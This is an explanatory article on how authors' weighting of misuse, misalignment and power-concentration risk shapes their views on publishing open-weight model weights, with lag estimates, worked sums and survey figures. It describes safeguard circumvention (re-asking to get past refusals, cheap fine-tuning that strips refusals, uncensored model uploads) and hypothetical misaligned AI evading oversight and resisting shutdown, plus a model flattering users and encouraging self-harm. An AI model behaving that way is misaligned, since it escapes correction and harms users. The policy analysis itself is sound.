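# How an author's division of AI risk relates to their position on open-weight models

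## What are the three kinds of AI risk, and what does publishing a model's weights change?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and users reach it only through a service that the developer can monitor, restrict or switch off. People who study AI disagree about whether publishing weights makes a catastrophe more or less likely, perhaps partly because they mean different things by "catastrophe". The three main dangers they discuss are misuse, misalignment and power concentration. Publishing weights could raise some of these risks and lower others, so an author's view of release may depend on which danger that author fears most.

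### Three dangers

Misuse means people deliberately using AI to cause great harm, for example with cyberattacks or biological weapons. A small group might want to start an epidemic and have some money but lack the training. A capable model could plan the work for them and explain why each attempt failed. The model isn't malfunctioning in this case, since it does what its users ask.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. For example, training might leave a model with such an aim, and a company might run thousands of copies of that model to do its research. The Axios explainer *Here's how AI could kill us all* describes the fear that the system would then evade oversight, replicate itself and resist being shut down. If systems like this take control from humans, that is an AI takeover, which many writers call loss of control.

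Power concentration means a company, government or small group gaining lasting and unaccountable control through AI. For example, a president who has lost an election and wants to stay in office has until now needed the cooperation of soldiers, police and clerks, some of whom could refuse. If AI systems did those jobs and answered only to the president, the president would no longer need those people to cooperate.

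The president's coup is also misuse, because a person is deliberately using AI to do great harm. Other cases fit more than one category too. Somebody might download a model and order it to spread across the internet and do damage, which begins as misuse and becomes a takeover if nobody, including the owner, can stop the system any longer. Or an executive might secretly train a company's models to serve that executive alone, which would leave users with a misaligned system and give the executive a route to power. Because of these overlaps, lists of dangers vary. Axios names only two broad paths, people weaponising AI and people losing control of it, and mentions centralised power as one of the things a rogue system might bring about. An author who uses those two categories would probably count the coup as misuse, so that author's figure for misuse would not be comparable with the figure of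 someone who counts coups separately.

### Totals, shares and rankings

Many people in the field sum up their worry as p(doom), their estimated probability of an AI catastrophe, but they disagree about what counts as one. According to Axios, some mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Axios lists estimates of 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% from Elon Musk, 10–25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and 10–20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton told CNN that anyone who offers such a figure is "really just making a wild guess".

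The Axios account does not break down any of these totals by danger, and such omissions are common. We can conclude little about release from a total without also knowing the author's risk split, meaning how the author divides concern among the dangers, in numbers or as a ranking.

Even a numerical split is easy to misread, because each share must be multiplied by the total probability of catastrophe to get an absolute probability. An author who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and assigns 30% of that to misuse thinks a misuse catastrophe has a 6% chance of happening. For a second author, who puts the total at 2% and assigns 90% of it to misuse, the chance is 1.8%. Misuse is the second author's main worry, but the first author thinks a misuse catastrophe is more than three times as likely. The categories also overlap, so the shares sum to 100% only if the author has decided which category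 a coup belongs in.

A ranking carries even less information. "Misuse first, then misalignment, then power concentration" fits both a split of 90, 9 and 1 percent and a split of 35, 33 and 32 percent. An author may also put a danger first because it would be the worst or because too few people are working on it, rather than because it is the most likely.

### What changes when the weights are public

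Weights are the numbers a model learns during training and uses to turn inputs into outputs. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges whether a model is open by the availability of its weights. Open-weight is a weaker condition than open-source. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders can alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

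Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, was in effect closed for eleven days before its weights were published. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced it on 16 July 2026, offered it through its own website and programming interface, and promised in its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* to release the weights by 27 July. Until then, Moonshot could monitor how people used the model and cut off anyone it chose. It also rationed access because demand exceeded its computing capacity, and within days it stopped taking new subscriptions, as Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. On 27 July Moonshot published the weights as a 1.56-terabyte download, according to Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*.

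Moonshot can close its own service, but it cannot take that download back. Anyone who holds a copy can keep it, change it and pass it on. Licence terms do not help much. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military users worked with models from the American company Meta even though Meta's licence forbade it.

Once a model's weights are published, its developer also can't monitor how people use downloaded copies. The developer of a closed model can scan requests with separate filtering programs, called classifiers, and ban accounts that look dangerous. Someone running a downloaded copy on private machines sends the developer nothing and has no reason to install the filters. For models with dangerous capabilities, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the result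 as a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse.

Some protections remain when a model's weights are published, chiefly refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. But anyone who downloads the weights can weaken that training through fine-tuning, a second, shorter round of training on new examples that costs far less than the original training. This can even happen by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training while adapting it to harmless work. Often fine-tuning isn't needed. When the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

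The effect of a release is the difference that publishing the weights makes to a given risk, compared with keeping the same model closed. How much protection a release removes therefore depends on how well the closed model's safeguards worked. The closed version of K3 was already permissive. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it before the weights were published, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. By publishing the weights on 27 July, Moonshot mainly gave up the option of adding better safeguards later.

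Publishing a model's weights also has benefits, and two of them bear directly on the other dangers. First, outsiders can study the model's internals. AISI says some safety research, including some of its own, needs the weights, which matters to anyone worried about misaligned systems. Without the training data, though, researchers may still struggle to explain why a model behaves as it does. Second, users become less dependent on the developer. A user with a private copy sends the developer no data, and the developer cannot alter or retire that copy. CSET counts this as a check on concentrated power, since more people can use and develop AI without relying on a handful of rich companies. CSET discusses only power within the AI industry, not whether open weights would help stop a government or the president in the example above.

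### How far open models trail

The open–closed lag is the time between a capability appearing in closed models and in open-weight ones. If the lag were years long, society would have years to prepare for whatever open models could do. AISI regards the lag as preparation time for cyber defenders, who can use the best closed systems to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have something similar without the safeguards.

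*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag between open-weight and closed models by counting back from the day a model's weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score on a general index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the research group's findings, includes estimates from its own general index and a second index for cyber skills. AISI measured the lag with 70 short hacking tasks and a set of simulated networks to attack. Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, a newsletter article written between K3's announcement and the release of its weights, gives a judgement rather than a measurement.

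| Published | Source | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| July 2026 | Interconnects | Overall, after K3's announcement | 3–5 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cyber, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

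According to Interconnects, K3 cut the lag to three to five months, from the six to nine that people had debated. But Epoch AI had already put the general lag at four months before K3 existed. Raschka finds that K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, closer than the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had been (130 days) but not as close as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (71 days). By these measures, K3 kept up an existing pace. It may have mattered more as a sign of what Chinese companies would go on publishing. Interconnects reports that within days Alibaba announced a 2.4-trillion-parameter model and said that it too would have open weights.

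Moonshot conceded that K3 trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol overall. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counts 12 of Moonshot's 35 published benchmarks on which K3 beat Fable 5, and 19 on which it beat GPT 5.6 Sol. Government testers at UK AISI and CAISI placed K3's hacking ability "significantly below" that of the most recent frontier models. Asked to turn 41 known browser flaws into working attacks, K3 never achieved full control of the target, whereas the strongest models did so on 20 of the 41 on average. In a simulated corporate network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, and the testers called their results preliminary. In *Import AI 465*, Jack Clark suspected that Moonshot had tuned K3 to the benchmarks at some cost to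 its general ability. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, and Interconnects warns that many of the people shaping this discussion have an incentive to play open models down. The government tests are better evidence for that reason, though they cover only cyber skills.

The lag probably differs by skill, but estimates disagree on which skill lags more. Epoch AI's figures give a longer lag for cyber than for general ability. CAISI found the opposite when it assessed GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model before K3. GLM-5.2's cyber skills resembled those of a closed model from February 2026, while its overall ability resembled that of one from December 2025.

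The latest figures are for K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that in October it scored 55 on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. By Raschka's measure, which uses a different index from the same firm, the model was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so an estimate made on a release date will be shorter than one made a month later. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

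These figures may misstate the lag between open and closed models. Closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, as Raschka says. The online analysis *How far behind are open models?* also describes a statistical bias that can make the lag look longer than it is. The first model to cross a threshold tends to be one that got lucky on the test, and if testers run more closed models than open ones, that model will more often be closed. All the estimates also describe the past, and AISI cautions that its figure does not predict whether open models will repeat the jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

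### Who can run a large open model

Anyone may download K3, but few people own a machine with enough memory to run it. K3 uses about 104 billion of its parameters for each piece of text it produces, but the computer has to keep all 2.8 trillion in memory. DigitalOcean, a cloud company, calculates that the weights alone take up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits per parameter. Fine-tuning needs higher precision, and using 8 or 16 bits doubles or quadruples the memory required.

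The easiest way to run Kimi K3 is on eight of Nvidia's B300 data-centre chips or eight comparable AMD chips, according to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) from the vLLM project, which makes a widely used program for running models. Moonshot itself recommends 64 or more chips, as quoted in Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026). Hyperstack, another cloud company, ran K3 on 32 older Nvidia chips that rent for $64 an hour in total, or about $46,000 for a month of continuous use. A company, a government or a well-funded criminal group could easily pay that, but most individuals could not.

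The individual has cheaper options. One is to buy access to an open model from another company that hosts it and charges by the amount of text processed. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long simulated attack cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A hosting company can monitor its customers if it chooses to, so buying access this way restores some of the oversight that releasing the weights removed. Another option is to run a smaller model on one's own computer, which avoids that oversight. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models, the most capable of their time, within a year or less.

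## How can people who agree on the facts reach opposite positions on release?

Two people can agree about what publishing a model's weights does to each danger and still disagree about whether a company should publish them, because one thinks misuse is the likeliest catastrophe and the other thinks power concentration is. The reasoning fits into a short sum. Take an author's probability for each of the three risks, multiply it by the effect of release on that risk (a percentage rise or fall), and add the three products:

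*Change in total risk = (misuse × effect on misuse) + (misalignment × effect on misalignment) + (concentration × effect on concentration)*

If the answer is negative, release lowers the total risk of catastrophe.

### A worked example

The three authors in this example and their numbers are fictional. Each author puts the total probability of an AI catastrophe at 20%. All three believe that publishing weights raises the risk of misuse by 40%, lowers the risk of power concentration by 20% and doesn't change the risk of misalignment. They differ only in how they divide the total among these three risks, which the table shows in percentage points.

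| Author's main fear | Misuse | Misalignment | Concentration | Change from release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 12 | 6 | 2 | +4.4 |
| Power concentration | 2 | 6 | 12 | −1.6 |
| Misalignment | 2 | 16 | 2 | +0.4 |

For the author who fears misuse, release adds 4.8 points of misuse risk (40% of 12) and removes 0.4 points of power-concentration risk (20% of 2), so the total rises from 20% to 24.4%. For the author who fears power concentration, release adds 0.8 points of misuse risk (40% of 2) and removes 2.4 points of power-concentration risk (20% of 12), so the total falls from 20% to 18.4%. These two would take opposite sides in a debate about open weights, although they have the same p(doom) and agree on the percentage by which release changes each risk.

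People who fear misalignment most can divide over open weights because their answer depends on how release affects misalignment risk, an effect the example set at zero. With that effect at zero, release raises total risk by only 0.4 points for the author who fears misalignment. Misalignment accounts for 16 points of this author's risk, so release lowers the total if it cuts misalignment risk by more than 2.5%. Suppose one person with this split thinks release lowers misalignment risk by 10%, because outside researchers can study the model. That person's total falls by 1.2 points. If another person with the same split thinks release raises misalignment risk by 10%, because it makes developers hurry, that person's total rises by 2 points. The same disagreement would not change the answer for either of the other authors. The one who fears misuse would favour release only if it cut misalignment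 risk by more than about 73%, and the one who fears concentration would oppose it only if it raised misalignment risk by more than about 27%.

It is hard to say whether releasing a model's weights raises or lowers the risk from misalignment. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, point out that public weights make it harder to ensure that people deploy a powerful model in an aligned way. But for now, widely available models also help alignment research, especially by independent researchers with little money. They do not settle the net effect on takeover and misuse.

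Overlapping categories can also distort the sum. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's definition of misuse includes a small group using obedient AI to subjugate everyone else, and they regard concentrated control of powerful AI as a crucial factor in that risk. Keeping weights closed might therefore increase some of what they call misuse. If 4 of the 12 misuse points in the example come from such coups, and release makes coups 20% less likely, release adds 2 points instead of 4.4.

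### What the sum leaves out

The sum treats every catastrophe as equally bad, but some are much worse than others. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory work. Such an epidemic would be terrible, but humanity would recover from it, as it would not from extinction. If the author who fears misuse is thinking of epidemics and considers one a tenth as bad as an AI takeover or a lasting dictatorship, the misuse term shrinks from 4.8 to 0.48 and release comes out almost neutral, at +0.08. If the author considers an epidemic a twentieth as bad, the result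 is −0.16, and the author who looked like the firmest opponent of release narrowly favours it.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, experts predicted that two measures together would bring the risk of an epidemic back close to its baseline. The first would require frontier models to stay closed and have safeguards against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's refusals. The second would require companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar material to screen their customers and orders. The experts apparently think access to models matters, but the forecast combines closed weights with jailbreak safeguards and screening, so it doesn't show how much risk releasing weights would add on its own.

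The sum also leaves out ordinary benefits. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor and Bommasani, 2024) lists innovation, competition, transparency and a wider distribution of decision-making power. The last of these partly belongs in the concentration term already, but the others have little to do with catastrophe. Once these benefits are included, the absolute level of risk matters as well as the shares. Without them, dividing all of an author's probabilities by ten makes the sum smaller but doesn't change its sign. But suppose two authors both think the benefits of release are worth one extra percentage point of catastrophe risk. The author who fears misuse and puts the total at 20% still opposes release, because it adds 4.4 points. Another author with the same split and a total of 2% gets an increase of 0.44 points and supports release. The AI safety researcher Ryan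 Greenblatt has made a cost-benefit estimate along these lines.

Positions on release can also depend on what other companies will do. If a rival is about to publish an equally capable model, a company changes little by withholding its own. Researchers use the term marginal risk for the risk a release adds to what is already available. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), marginal risk is minimal when an open model only repeats abilities that are cheap and easy to get elsewhere, but most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with such alternatives. Kapoor and Bommasani had found the same gap two years earlier in research on several dangers, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. They concluded that people disagreed about misuse partly because they had studied different parts of the problem and made different assumptions. Some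 disputes over release are therefore about its effects, not about how to divide AI risk.

Similar models from other developers would probably shrink both the benefits and the harms of a release. If a coming substitute reduces the rise in misuse risk and the fall in concentration risk to a tenth of their size, a release that was net harmful stays net harmful, and one that was net beneficial stays net beneficial. The balance can change if the substitutes are available mainly to attackers, because the release then adds less misuse risk but still reduces concentration risk. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) contains a version of this argument, in which open weights do not mainly help determined adversaries because they already get frontier capabilities from closed models through jailbreaks and distillation (training their own model on a closed model's outputs). In the worked example, the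 author who fears misuse would favour release if it raised misuse risk by less than about 3.3% and still cut concentration risk by 20%.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) estimates separately how long withholding a model delays attackers and defenders. In its illustrative baseline, a well-resourced attacker who cannot get the withheld model finds an adequate substitute after 1.05 years on average, and an ordinary defender after 1.43 years. Assuming that substitutes turn up at a constant rate, the chance of still lacking one after a year is 39% for the attacker and 50% for the defender. If the withheld model would be equally useful to both, publishing it gives more new capability to the defender than to the well-resourced attacker. But opportunistic attackers, who have almost no other route, gain nearly the whole benefit of the model. Whether "others will release it anyway" is a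 good argument therefore depends on which attackers an author is worried about.

Commey also compares four policies: keeping a model closed, giving it to selected defenders before publishing it, publishing it with safeguards, and publishing it with almost none. Over 2,048 combinations of assumptions, publishing with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of cases, defenders first in 31.3%, staying closed in 18.3% and publishing with almost no safeguards in 6.8%. These shares are not probabilities and depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose, but they move in the same way as the sum. Staying closed was best in 2.5% of cases where opportunistic misuse was lowest and in 38.2% where it was highest. Its share fell from 25.8% to 12.7% as the expected losses from closed control itself, such as political capture, increased, and from 31.5% to 6.5% as the benefits of wider access grew. Commey does not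 model AI takeover, so the comparison cannot help the author who fears misalignment.

Finally, the effects of release change as models improve. If a model knows too little biology to help an attacker, publishing it adds nothing to the risk of an epidemic, but a later model might add a lot. Someone can therefore consistently support releasing today's open models and oppose releasing models two generations ahead. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also warns that if evaluators always assess marginal risk by comparing a new model with the ones already available, each release may look almost harmless while the small additions build up into a substantial risk. An author may therefore accept one release and still oppose a general policy of releasing.

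### Bostrom's analysis of openness

People were arguing about this trade-off long before companies released models like Kimi K3. *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016) describes a debate that had grown over the previous year, both inside and outside the AI safety community, and notes that many people feared concentrating the power to create advanced AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, wrote the first full analysis and knew of no earlier academic work directly on the question. His *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* appeared as a technical report in 2016 and in a journal the following year. Bostrom used "openness" mainly to mean publishing code, algorithms and scientific ideas as promptly as practicable. He did not include weights, so his analysis only partly carries over to them.

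Bostrom considers two problems. The control problem, which corresponds to misalignment, is how to make AI systems do what their designers intend. The political problem, which includes power concentration and much of misuse, is how to ensure that the people and institutions AI empowers use it for the common good.

Openness could make the control problem worse by making the race between developers closer. If every developer has the same algorithms, the leader's advantage shrinks. Suppose a safety method takes six months to design and test once the rest of the system works. A developer with a long lead can wait and stay ahead, but in a close race the wait could hand the lead to somebody less careful. The same goes for a safety method that makes the AI run much slower. Having more competitors near the front also makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without safeguards. The lags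 measured in 2026 were roughly three to seven months, so a six-month pause would use up most or all of a leading closed developer's advantage over open models.

But openness also lets outsiders work on safety. Bostrom suggests that developers can fool themselves more easily about whether a system is safe than about what it can do, because they get more objective feedback about its abilities. Outsiders might correct that bias. And because everyone benefits from safety, people without a commercial stake may be more inclined to work on it.

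Politically, openness makes it less likely that one developer will monopolise the benefits of AI. Bostrom quotes Elon Musk's argument from OpenAI's founding that the best defence against misuse is to give AI to as many people as possible. Bostrom is less confident, because if everybody has the algorithms, computing power matters more, so influence would tend to follow existing wealth and power. If hardware is plentiful and only one last insight is missing, openness could even help a small group take control of the future, because that group could add its insight to everybody else's published work.

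Bostrom also worries about a world with many independent powers. If engineering a destructive microbe becomes cheap while defending against it stays expensive, someone will eventually release one, and this becomes more likely as more people hold the technology. This is the misuse argument against open weights, and Bostrom sets it directly against the hope of spreading power.

Bostrom judges that, for someone who wants to minimise existential risk (roughly, extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential), the effects of a tighter race are negative on balance for both problems, while outside safety work counts in favour of openness. He gives no probabilities or risk split, only the direction of each effect, and calls his conclusions tentative. They also depend on whose interests count. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so a person who cares mainly about people alive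 today has a stronger reason to want AI soon. That person may also welcome a closer race, because it makes it more likely that the benefits will be widely shared. Someone who gives future generations equal weight will care more about avoiding extinction. These two people could agree on the risk split and the effects of release and still disagree about whether to release.

Bostrom considers starting open and closing later. If dangerous AI is still far off, information published now would probably have spread anyway by the time it mattered, so early openness adds little risk. But a developer who can close later has not credibly promised to share the benefits of advanced AI, and such a promise was one of the main reasons for being open. Moonshot cannot withdraw the weights of Kimi K3, but releasing them does not prevent it from keeping a later model closed.

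Gan (2026) uses a mathematical model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* and reaches the opposite conclusion about racing. Three labs decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. All of them would lose everything in a catastrophe, which Gan interprets as misalignment, but a lab that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. Each lab therefore gains from speed and bears only part of the danger it creates. In the baseline, the labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. A common limit on research would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the probability to 4.1%. If every lab published its findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and all of them would slow to that safer pace without a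 rule.

The probabilities are illustrative, and Gan explains that real releases fall short of the ideal because they come late, labs keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what the labs publish. An open-weight release also doesn't fully disclose how the developer built the model. It probably leaves developers in the situation Bostrom describes, with shorter leads but still a race to win. Bostrom does accept part of Gan's reasoning, since developers who expect to share the benefits even if they lose would have less reason to put speed before safety.

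### Barak on control and distribution

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI and Harvard, describes the trade-off in a personal essay published in July 2026 on the blog Windows on Theory, *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* Barak imagines that AI has gone very badly and considers how that might have happened. The essay arranges the possible remedies between "control" and "distribution". Control includes reserving frontier models for governments or trusted parties, restricting what researchers publish and restricting open models. Distribution means spreading AI widely and making governments and labs more transparent about how they use it. Barak expects neither extreme to work well, because a measure against one danger can make another worse.

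Barak names power concentration as a reason for distribution, but does not think every kind of misuse calls for control. AI will probably help cyber defenders more than attackers, in Barak's view, since cheaper programming makes bugs easier to fix and even small organisations could have AI security staff working around the clock. Barak would therefore put at least as much effort into equipping defenders as into blocking attackers, while accepting that attackers may adopt the technology sooner. Barak is less sure about biological weapons and supports model restrictions there, but mainly to buy time for better virus detection, faster vaccines and screening of DNA orders. Open models are improving steadily, and Barak does not expect restrictions to block access to dangerous information for ever. In the sum, this would split misuse into a biological term that release increases and a cyber term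 that release might reduce.

Barak leans towards distribution and says this is because of a particular concern about concentrated power. That concern makes Barak distrust measures that hand more control to a supposedly good AI, reduce competition or limit advanced AI to a chosen few. Barak wants restrictions to address specific, measurable risks. But Barak gives no numerical risk split, and the most likely bad outcome in the essay is a "hot mess", in which many smaller failures combine, rather than any of the three dangers alone. Barak thinks the scheming needed for a sudden AI takeover is less likely than some fear, though impossible to rule out, and expects warning signs.

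Barak's essay lists restrictions on open models as a form of control but takes no position on when weights should be public, so any claim that he wants companies to publish frontier weights is an inference. One of the essay's main arguments depends on closed models. Barak imagines a North Korean intelligence officer who would not mind a refusal from an American model but would fear being caught. That deterrent works only if the developer can see what its users do. Much of the distribution Barak wants could come from closed models that anyone may use under monitoring. Release would then affect power concentration less than if the alternative were a model reserved for governments and the lab's own staff.

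Three days later, in *All Watched Over* (2026), Barak worried that concentration of power, in a few organisations or in AI itself, could be the "default path". Intelligence keeps requiring more computing power, data and electricity, so AI systems are moving into ever larger data centres that few can afford. Bostrom made a similar point, that computing power matters more when everybody has the algorithms. This limits how much open weights can reduce concentration, because most people who may legally download a model as large as K3 will still depend on somebody else's computers to run it. An author who shares Barak's fear but expects computing power to decide who rules would assume a much smaller fall than the 20% in the worked example.

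## Do authors who fear misuse most oppose release?

In the worked example, the author who fears misuse most also opposes release most firmly, but real authors vary more. One group of biosecurity researchers has argued that preventing mass deaths requires keeping the weights of highly capable models private. Others who focus on misuse regard open weights as good overall, but want developers to test models before release or release them in stages. None of these authors divides the risk numerically, and only one explicitly ranks misuse above takeover.

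### Rankings and positions

The clearest opposition came from the biologist Kevin Esvelt's group at MIT. In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) concluded that avoiding the spread of weights appears "necessary – but not sufficient" to stop people from using highly capable AI to cause mass harm. They argue that even if developers learned to make models refuse every dangerous request, publishing the weights would undo that success. They openly base their position on misuse, the only danger they discuss, and do not compare it with takeover.

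Even then, their opposition depended on how capable a model was. They thought unrestricted access to the models of 2023 arguably did not yet do more harm than good, but that access to future models would. The largest open-weight language model at the time was Meta's Llama-2-70B, so their view of later models, including those of 2026, was a prediction. They proposed liability rather than a simple ban. Developers who publish weights, or fail to protect them from theft, would be liable for any resulting catastrophe above a set size, whoever caused it, much as owners of nuclear power plants are. They would have to buy insurance, with a premium that rose with the model's ability in biology and was zero for a model that offered no feasible path to catastrophe.

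Geoffrey Hinton has called for a ban. In *AI can't be slowed down, Hinton says*, Balakrishnan and McIntyre report that he compared publishing big models to letting people buy nuclear weapons at Radio Shack, an American chain of electronics shops. This is a misuse argument, because it concerns who can get hold of something dangerous, but it does not show that Hinton opposes open models because he fears misuse more than takeover. In *AI Pioneer Hinton Warns Super-Intelligent AI Threatens Human Existence*, Margaronis (2025) reported that in December 2025 Hinton was warning about superintelligent AI, cyberattacks, biological warfare and mass unemployment together. The Axios list does not split his 10–20% estimate of catastrophe by danger either.

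Adam Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, ranks misuse above loss of control. In *Guardrails Under Test*, Hadley (2026) calls existential scenarios "very low in probability" and complains that AI escaping human control absorbs attention and money that should go to countering terrorism, fraud and child abuse. Hadley still writes that none of this is a case against publishing open weights, because organisations need open models for privacy, cost and independence, and that the future of AI probably depends on them. Hadley calls on developers to try to remove their own model's safeguards before release and publish the results. If the safeguards come off and the model is highly capable, Hadley writes, the right response may be "a controlled release or none".

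The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, also centres on misuse, but for a different reason. It leaves out loss of control because the two organisations see no substantial evidence that publishing a model's weights makes that risk worse than offering the same model as a closed service. This is a judgement about the effect of release, not about which catastrophe is most likely. In the sum, they set the effect on misalignment at zero and weigh only misuse and accidents against the benefits of openness. They conclude that most models can be released freely but a few should not be. Z.AI makes the open-weight GLM models, so it has a commercial interest in rules that permit release.

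### Why public weights could make misuse worse

These authors all argue that people can remove a published model's safeguards, that the developer cannot take the model back, and that a handful of attackers can do enormous harm.

A 2026 evaluation by Yong and colleagues compared Kimi K2.5, an open-weight predecessor of K3, with two closed models, GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and with the open-weight DeepSeek V3.2. According to Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*, K2.5 matched the closed models in abilities that serve both legitimate and harmful purposes, but refused significantly fewer requests related to weapons of mass destruction. An expert could cut its refusals on a standard set of harmful requests from 100% to 5% in about ten hours, with less than $500 of computing, and the modified model kept nearly all its abilities. Some of the researchers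 were affiliated with a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which sells closed models, but their result agrees with what others have found. It also shows that an ordinary safety test reveals little about an open model, since a developer who tested only the published version on that set of requests would have reported a perfect score.

Most people could not remove a model's safeguards themselves, but they can download a model whose safeguards someone else has removed. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, that people had modified specifically to have no safeguards. Concordia AI and Z.AI divide potential attackers into four groups, from ordinary users to organisations with resources like a developer's. They stress that these groups interact, since one professional team can strip a model's safeguards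 and republish it for anyone to download. They also cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous abilities more in larger models.

Developers have few ways to stop this. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026, first posted in September 2025), Casper, O'Brien and colleagues describe 16 unsolved technical problems, from choosing training data to tracing modified copies. They think that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at most make removing them onerous. In a talk, Casper estimates that the best methods developers apply after the main training withstand "a few dozen, maybe a couple hundred" steps of hostile fine-tuning, where each step is one small adjustment of the weights.

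Casper and colleagues use two OpenAI models to illustrate that releasing a model's weights is permanent. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. The company cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

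The claim that a few attackers are enough applies best to biology, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei also worries about a biological attack. Gopal and colleagues note that variants of the COVID-19 virus crossed the world in weeks, whereas developing and distributing countermeasures took more than a year. They cite an estimate that as many as 30,000 researchers already have the laboratory skills to assemble an influenza virus. If, for illustration, each person with such skills has a one-in-a-million chance of trying to start an epidemic in a given year, the chance that at least one of the 30,000 tries is about 3%. If an AI tutor raised the number of skilled people to a million, the chance would be about 63%. Almost all of those people would be harmless, but the developer of a published model could not identify the rare exceptions.

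Gopal and colleagues tested the first part of this reasoning with 17 volunteers, from complete novices to graduate students in synthetic biology. The volunteers played openly malicious bioterrorists trying to learn how to obtain a historical pandemic virus, one that would probably not spread today. They questioned two versions of Llama-2-70B, the ordinary one and one further trained to answer anything. The ordinary version almost always refused overtly malicious requests, so the researchers used it to represent a future model with near-perfect safeguards. The modified version nearly always tried to help, and all but one of the volunteers found it much more useful. Nobody produced a fully workable plan in the one to three hours available, though one volunteer came close. The modification cost about $200, while training the original model cost roughly $5 million.

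The experiment shows a wide gap between the two versions, but no volunteers used only a search engine, so it does not measure how much either version adds to ordinary research. The group also scored the conversations against its own checklist of necessary information, and no one had to do any laboratory work.

The best evidence on the size of the danger is still the Forecasting Research Institute's expert survey. The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise an influenza virus. With both DNA screening and closed, jailbreak-resistant models, the figure falls to 0.4%. The question concerned epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people, so the difference is at least 850 expected deaths in that year. But if DNA screening accounts for most of this reduction, publishing weights might add little to the risk in a world with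 good screening.

### Measuring risk against what attackers already have

The usual reply is that most of what a model can tell an attacker is already on the internet or available from a closed model. Gopal and colleagues accept that the information is public, but they argue that a model makes it easier to understand and helps people judge more quickly whether an idea is feasible. They also argue that people are more likely to act on ideas that look easy.

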